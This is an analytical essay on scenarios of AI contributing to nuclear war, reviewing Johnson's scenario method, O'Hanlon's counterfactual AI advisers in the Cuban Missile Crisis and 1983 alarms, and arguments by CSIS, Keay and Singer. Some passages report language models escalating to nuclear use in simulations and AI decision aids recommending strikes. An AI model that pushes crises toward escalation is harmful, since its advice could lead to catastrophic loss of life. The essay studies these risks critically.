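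Delegation is also one of the least likely steps. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines, now or later. Johnson partly agrees. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), he reports a broad consensus among experts and nuclear-armed states against delegating such decisions to AI in advance, though he doubts it will last if states compete to move first. The strike on Guam would also break China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

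The deception in the opening step has partial precedents. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts how, in 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. In 2017, American soldiers and their families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders by text message, which the authorities quickly debunked. These cases show that false information can reach the right people and even provoke a threat from a minister. The incidents did not escalate further, although neither happened during a war.

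In another scenario, the US uses an AI-assisted cyber intrusion to find out whether a Chinese nuclear exercise is real. China discovers the intrusion and takes it for the start of an attack. In the remaining scenario, Russian proxies spread false evidence of Chinese missile movements. The US plants malware in China's missiles and lets Beijing know, and China strikes before it can lose them.

Johnson says the scenarios meet Fearon's rule that mechanisms should not interact. But he concludes from them that the causal chains were "interdependent and mutually reinforcing", which the rule excludes. He may well be right that real crises are like this. If so, either the rule counts against writing such scenarios, or it is the wrong rule to apply to them.

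### Can a story support a hypothesis?

Johnson hypothesizes that nuclear rivals are more likely to use force in ways that could lead to nuclear conflict if they have disruptive new technology. If E is such an escalation and T is the technology, this means P(E | T) > P(E | no T). He ends each scenario by observing that the events would have been impossible or much less likely without the technology, and he counts this as support for the hypothesis.

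It cannot be support of that kind, because Johnson put the technology into the plot himself.

Removing AI from the scenario prevents that war, but doesn't show which wars could start without AI or which ones AI might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that new technology opens a path to nuclear war with a 3% chance, while better early warning cuts the chance of war through older kinds of false alarm from 6% to 2%. The total chance of war falls from 6% to about 5%, despite the new path. Johnson lists possible benefits of this sort in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, including more time for commanders to decide.

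A scenario can support the more modest claim that a certain route to war is possible. Anyone who believes hackers could never set off a nuclear war has to say which step in the false-flag story could not happen. Showing that the route is possible is enough for Johnson's purpose of unsettling planners, and he calls the scenarios illustrative.

A possible scenario may still be very unlikely, even when each step seems reasonable, because its probability falls quickly as uncertain steps are added. The false-flag scenario has five steps. If each had, for illustration, a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%. At 80% per step, it would be about 33%.

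Johnson can fairly reply that scenarios that look improbable one by one can matter when taken together. If ten independent chains of events each had a 3% chance of running to the end, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one did. But his three scenarios are not independent. They all involve the same two countries and the same mutual suspicion, so all three would be less likely if leaders were calmer than he assumes.

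Detail also makes a story more persuasive but less probable, an effect that Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied in experiments. Johnson knows this and wants to use the effect to get people to take seriously a danger they normally dismiss. They may then overestimate the danger, and without probabilities they have no way to tell whether they have.

Johnson declines to give probabilities for his scenarios. He argues that world politics is too hard to model, that people are bad at judging probabilities intuitively, and that estimates can only crudely represent an endless range of futures. By contrast, Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, report an expert estimate of a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the US and China by 2030. The estimate rises to 3.4% if the US deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1%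 if it does not.

Such figures may be badly wrong, and a peaceful 2030 would hardly show whether 1.3% or 3.4% had been the better estimate. But they let a reader compare one danger with another and check the forecasters' reasoning. For instance, the three figures are consistent only if the forecasters thought deployment had roughly a 9% chance of happening. Johnson's scenarios give a reader no way to judge whether a planner should worry more about hacked satellites or fake missile sightings.

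### The Taiwan scenarios of 2024

Johnson used the method again in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024). The paradox is that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but may encourage smaller conflicts, because each side trusts the other not to go too far. On the "red-line" reading, small conflicts between nuclear powers carry a negligible risk of nuclear war. Johnson favours the "brinkmanship" reading, which draws on Schelling and holds that these conflicts always carry some risk of nuclear war.

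One of the two scenarios is a "flash war" over Taiwan in 2030. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel, and a wave of disinformation and cyberattacks follows. At 07:20 an American decision aid classes Chinese movements as a major threat and recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait. China's decision aid then raises its estimate of the likelihood of an American attack and recommends hitting American bases first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and the exchange kills millions.

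AI matters far more in this scenario than in the false-flag one. Leaders approve the attacks, so the plot depends on automation bias and speed, and it could hardly unfold in 85 minutes without the two decision aids. The scenario's weak point is that Johnson introduces the American system as an aid for "non-lethal" work such as logistics and energy management, but does not explain how it came to recommend a nuclear strike. A planner would probably learn most from that explanation.

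Johnson had already told this story in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, where it is set in 2025, and Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) describes it as the opening of *AI and the Bomb*. The article's 2030 version keeps the plot but has President Lai win an election early that year, although Taiwan elects its president every four years and is due to vote in 2028 and 2032. The story would work without this change to the election calendar.

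The flash war in Johnson's story, set in June 2025, did not happen. He never offered the story as a forecast, so this doesn't count against him, but it shows how little could refute the story. In 2022 he wanted scenarios to be falsifiable, but by 2024 he conceded that the approach "uses non-falsifiable hypotheses". He also described the range of plausible futures as finite, after earlier calling possible futures infinite. Both can be true if his criteria rule out most possible futures, but a finite range can still be far too large to explore with two stories.

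The other scenario extends the story of the Chinese drones that must decide on their own whether to attack an American carrier group. The drones start the fighting by disabling the carrier, but people make the decisions that turn it nuclear. The US bombs a base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines, and Beijing takes this for an attack on its deterrent. China then strikes bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii.

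Johnson concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship reading, but this conclusion has the same circularity problem. He mentions other outcomes only in notes, such as the possibility that commanders might buy time and avert the war. Working out that version in equal detail would have been a better test, because it would have shown which decisions the outcome depends on.

### Machine-made futures

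AI could help write many versions of a crisis, which is slow to do by hand. In 2022 Johnson suggested using machine learning to look for conditions in which "perfect storms" might form, to challenge conventional wisdom rather than to make predictions. Planners could use a model as a "red team", a group that attacks a plan from the opponent's point of view. The model could produce hundreds of variations of a crisis, including some that end peacefully.

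By 2026 Johnson was warning of three risks from such AI-generated futures, which he calls "synthetic foresight". Repeated simulations may make unlikely routes to war seem normal. Software may present an ambiguous act as clear evidence of hostile intent. And each side may react to its own simulations in ways that confirm the other's predictions.

He illustrates the last risk with a fictional crisis in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa, so American commanders raise their alert level and disperse aircraft. China's system classifies these moves as preparation for an attack and reports a 91% chance of an American strike. China then mobilises its missiles, which raises the American estimate to 95%. This increase reflects China's response to the American alert, so it is not evidence of what China intended at the start.

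Real people may be less compliant than those in the scenarios. Johnson cites a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He worries that such delay could be dangerous, but it would at least interrupt such a loop.

Planners already use AI-generated scenarios. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, ran AI simulations after an October 2025 exercise in which 15 participants played out a nuclear conflict between the US and China. Both suggested that a war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear use, which would not automatically become an all-out exchange. The simulations drew on the exercise's findings, so they don't independently confirm them. The result also shows why Johnson worries about normalisation, because a planner could take it as a warning about how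 fragile the limits are or as reassurance that a small nuclear war is survivable.

Red-teaming and synthetic foresight can use the same software and differ mainly in when and how people use it. A team comparing many stories in peacetime, with no probabilities attached, has time to question them, while a commander who sees one story marked "82%" during a crisis does not. Johnson's refusal to attach numbers to his scenarios looks wiser in a crisis, where a precise figure could be mistaken for knowledge. Peacetime use also carries some risk, since he expects that scenarios can end up in plans and doctrine.

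Johnson's proposals also conflict on training data. In 2024 he suggested training AI on realistic fiction about future wars. In 2026 he argued that language models lean towards escalation partly because writing about war dwells on escalation and neglects the crises that people defused. At least three of his five scenarios from 2022 and 2024 end in nuclear use, and none has both sides pulling back before it is too late. Training a model on them would therefore add to the material he blames for the lean towards escalation.

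## What would AI have changed in the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1983 alarms?

Johnson sets his scenarios in the future and does not add AI to any past near miss, but his open-access work refers to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In his 2022 article on counterfactuals, he counts the crisis as a nuclear close call and as a failure of deterrence theory, because deterrence did not prevent the kind of confrontation it was meant to prevent. He also notes that it took several decades to discover how much misperception had contributed, and he recommends more archival work on near misses.

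*The AI Commander* does not appear to reimagine the Cuban Missile Crisis with AI. Neither Johnson's chapter titles nor the University of Aberdeen's description of the book names a historical crisis.

### O'Hanlon's three close calls

In *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, imagines that governments had AI during past Cold War crises and trusted it to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or pre-empt an expected attack. His imagined system has learned the doctrine and procedures of the day, perhaps from many invented scenarios that reflect them.

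In October 1962, President Kennedy knew that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba, but not how many warheads had arrived. By O'Hanlon's account, almost all his advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes. A system trained on doctrine might well have recommended them too. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could show that the warheads were absent, so destroying the missiles before they became operational would have seemed cautious. But the Soviets had also sent tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, and their submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes, so air strikes could easily have led to nuclear use.

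Kennedy instead ordered a naval quarantine of Cuba and negotiated privately with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after the United States offered to remove its missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba. O'Hanlon attributes Kennedy's caution to his combat experience in the Second World War and to the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when the CIA failed to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles. This gives Kennedy a little too much credit, since Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also argued for restraint. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer points out in AI Frontiers that officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first frantic days and later dropped them.

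In September 1983, the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov saw sensor readings of five American missiles that would land within perhaps 20 minutes. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, since five missiles could do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would only provoke retaliation, and he did not recommend a response. O'Hanlon first says it is anyone's guess whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion, but later says an AI-directed control centre would probably have got it wrong, perhaps by taking the five missiles for a strike on the Soviet leadership. His first judgement seems safer, because Petrov's inference was simple enough for a programmer to have written it as a rule.

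Two months later, in a NATO exercise called Able Archer, forces placed dummy warheads on nuclear-capable aircraft. Relations were already tense, and the US was about to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, a very short flight from Moscow. Soviet intelligence could not tell that the warheads were fake, so Soviet forces readied real ones, and American intelligence saw them doing it. O'Hanlon thinks most American officials would have suspected a Soviet plan to attack under cover of the exercise, because they assumed Moscow knew it was only an exercise. A system trained on doctrine would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to put real warheads on American systems.

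O'Hanlon's premise is an AI that makes the launch decision, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 never to allow. His examples fit an AI adviser better, because Petrov could only recommend a response and the imagined system in the Able Archer case only recommends an alert. In Cuba the danger would have begun with a conventional attack, so O'Hanlon wants the ban to cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons too.

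### An AI adviser in October 1962

Suppose Kennedy had still made the decision himself but had an AI decision aid from 16 October, the day he learned of the missiles. The aid would immediately have helped to search aerial photographs and estimate when each launch site would be ready, but it could not have found warheads that no sensor could detect. If it had been trained on American doctrine, it would probably have recommended an air strike, and its readiness estimates would have given supporters of a strike a deadline to cite.

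Most of the people in the room already wanted a strike. The AI aid's recommendation would have looked like independent confirmation, although the aid and the Joint Chiefs had learned from the same doctrine. If a strike is as likely to be right as wrong before any advice, and each adviser judges correctly 70% of the time, then agreement between two independent advisers in favour of a strike raises the chance that it is right to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If the second adviser only repeats what the first one learned, the chance stays at 70%.

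The aid would probably also have repeated Kennedy's mistake about Soviet motives. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) says Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and that a stronger stand at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin would have stopped him. If so, giving up the missiles in Turkey would have confirmed the impression of weakness. Evidence that came to light under Mikhail Gorbachev suggests that Khrushchev actually thought Kennedy more resolute than he was. Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and wanted missiles there to deter it, and he kept the shipments secret so that the US navy would not turn them back.

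Kennedy might still have resisted the AI's advice. He rejected the Joint Chiefs' recommendation, and the Bay of Pigs had taught him to distrust confident officials, so there is no obvious reason the same advice from a machine would have swayed him. It would have had more influence on undecided advisers, or on a president with less reason for suspicion.

The aid could also have helped Kennedy. If he had asked what Soviet forces might do after an air strike, a good answer would have included a nuclear attack on American warships or on the US base at Guantanamo Bay, even without proof that the warheads had arrived. So whether the aid made war more likely would have depended heavily on its training and on the questions people asked it.

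### Could a well-built system have corrected human errors?

O'Hanlon concedes that very good AI might have favoured restraint in all three cases, perhaps more reliably than some humans. Johnson also accepts, in the brinkmanship article, that AI could ease the stress of a crisis and make people less prone to groupthink. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, reports that he ended a talk by saying AI could reduce the risk of human error.

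CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which examines what the Cuban crisis would look like "at machine speed", gives a more specific reason for optimism. Wars are rare, so an algorithm that learns from states' past behaviour would usually treat war as an unlikely explanation for a rival's actions.

Petrov's alarm shows how this could work. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that the sensors would detect a real attack 99% of the time, and that they gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a real attack after an alarm is

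0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%.

A system using this calculation would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, regardless of the number of missiles. But if its designers had set the initial chance of attack at 1 in 100 because they thought relations were so bad, the same alarm would have implied about a 91% chance of attack. No nuclear power has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so designers have no past cases from which to work out the right starting figure.

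O'Hanlon and CSIS differ mainly because they assume different training data. O'Hanlon's system may have learned from invented scenarios, in which war could be common, while CSIS assumes training on the historical record, in which war is rare. The language models of 2026 fit neither description well, because they have learned from a huge range of text, including histories of Cuba and of Petrov. This training might help them recognise a false alarm, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real one.

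Long deliberation does not guarantee restraint either. The models in Payne's simulation produced about 760,000 words of reasoning, which King's College London's *Shall we play a game* puts at roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers. Nearly all the games still escalated to the nuclear level.

Of the errors in these three crises, better software would most plausibly have corrected the Soviet sensor error, by recognising reflected sunlight. During Able Archer, an AI aid could have compared the timing of the Soviet preparations with NATO's schedule and suggested that Moscow was reacting to the exercise.

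Khrushchev's motives would have been much harder for AI to infer. Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein spent several years searching archives in four countries and interviewing former officials, but found no hard evidence of the motives for some key decisions. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev shared all his reasoning with even his closest advisers, and Khrushchev told various officials what they wanted to hear. An AI system with access to more Soviet conversations might therefore have been more confident without being more accurate. It could still have offered fear of a US invasion of Cuba as an alternative explanation, since Washington had tried to overthrow Castro the year before.

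CSIS also ran two crisis exercises in early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played one nuclear power in a fictional dispute with another, which the designers had scripted to keep escalating. The researchers randomly varied whether players knew the extent of the rival's AI capabilities. Knowing this made no statistically significant difference to how players first responded, and in both groups more than 60% combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and military measures.

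With so few players, only a large difference would probably have shown up. The games also varied what players knew about the enemy's AI and gave them no AI adviser of their own, so they can't show whether one would have changed Kennedy's decision.

### AI in 1962 as a "miracle world"

Johnson asks for "realistic" scenarios, which stay within what is technologically possible, and contrasts them with implausible "miracle worlds". O'Hanlon's exercise breaks this rule, because nobody could have built an AI adviser of this kind in 1962.

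Adding an AI adviser to the Cuban Missile Crisis would also change much else. A United States with computers that could advise a president on nuclear strategy might have detected the Soviet missiles on their way to Cuba, and Khrushchev, knowing this, might never have tried to send them in secret. The Soviet Union might have had similar computers.

Even small changes to the record can cause this problem. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost, he would probably have preferred an air strike to a blockade. But he might also have sent enough American forces to the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro, and then Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

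A miracle world can still be useful for testing an idea, and Lebow argues that plausible and miracle worlds suit different purposes. O'Hanlon's exercise makes sense as a test of doctrine. He asks whether the rules of the day would have produced the decisions that Kennedy, Petrov and Perroots made, and in each case he has reason to think they might not have. A planner can conclude from this that doctrine alone is poor training material, whatever computers could or couldn't do in 1962.

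The exercise is a much weaker test of whether people are better than machines, because O'Hanlon chose three cases in which somebody showed restraint. His essay also mentions a case in which people did not, when Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory in September 1983, the month of Petrov's alarm, killing everyone on board.

### How detailed alternatives change expert judgement

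Imagining how a crisis might have gone wrong can also change how dangerous it seems. Tetlock and Lebow tested this on foreign policy experts, using the Cuban Missile Crisis. In one experiment, the first group judged how inevitable the crisis had been. A second group answered the same questions after seeing three points at which events could have taken a different turn, and a third also saw arguments for why each different turn was plausible. The more of this material the experts received, the more they thought events could have gone otherwise.

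In another experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts when some form of peaceful resolution became inevitable, and also when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. The answers should match, because peace is inevitable exactly when every violent outcome is impossible. If an expert thought peace was 80% likely on a given day, the violent outcomes together could have only the remaining 20%. But Lebow reports that the experts judged violent outcomes substantially more likely when asked about them directly than their answers about peace implied, even though the two questions were almost side by side in the questionnaire.

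The experts' answers to the two questions were inconsistent, but the experiment cannot show which answer was closer to the truth. Lebow thinks counterfactuals help correct hindsight bias, which makes a peaceful ending look safer than it was. People may also overestimate the likelihood of whatever they have just pictured in detail. The three-group experiment fits both interpretations, though as experts, the participants probably knew most of the facts already, so at least part of the change seems to come from where they directed their attention.

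O'Hanlon's essay gives readers three occasions on which war might have started and an argument for each, which puts them in a similar position to the experts who received the most material. Johnson's scenarios are likely to affect readers in the same way. A simple check would be to ask readers to estimate the chances of both war and peace, and to reconcile the two figures if they don't add up to 100%.

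### The argument that AI will not start a nuclear war

In his June 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Singer argues that the prospect of AI making launch decisions gets far too much attention. Like Johnson, he points to the risk of manipulated data and the lack of any data on nuclear war. American law also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

Singer's main reason is political. Leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would not forgive them if they did. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Singer adds that armed forces have little need for AI here because they choose most nuclear targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

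In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI will be most useful for mapping how a crisis could escalate. He simulated future wars hundreds of times and found that nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war in one region, before its survival as a state was at stake. Escalation often remained limited. Tabletop exercises led him to similar conclusions, but he had also given the model insights from wargames, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Such a map could have shown Kennedy how an air strike might lead to nuclear use. It could also have suggested that nuclear use would stay limited, which might have made the strike look like an acceptable risk.

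Singer is persuasive about launch decisions but less so about advice. He denies that leaders would blindly follow an AI against their own judgement, but advice can influence leaders who don't follow it blindly. In the illustration above, the aid would have worked by strengthening the advisers who wanted a strike. Singer's point about self-confident leaders also doesn't cover people like Petrov and Perroots, whose assessments shaped what their superiors did. A government could automate much of Petrov's job without any leader giving up authority over nuclear weapons.

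Singer thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. Americans falsely believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and later in missiles, and these beliefs contributed to the Cuban crisis. A rival's AI capabilities are harder to estimate than its missiles.

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and decide how to respond. Singer says hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, cut this to less than ten minutes. Kennedy's advisers had days to abandon their most dangerous ideas. Petrov had perhaps 20 minutes, and an officer who saw a hypersonic weapon approaching would have less than half that.
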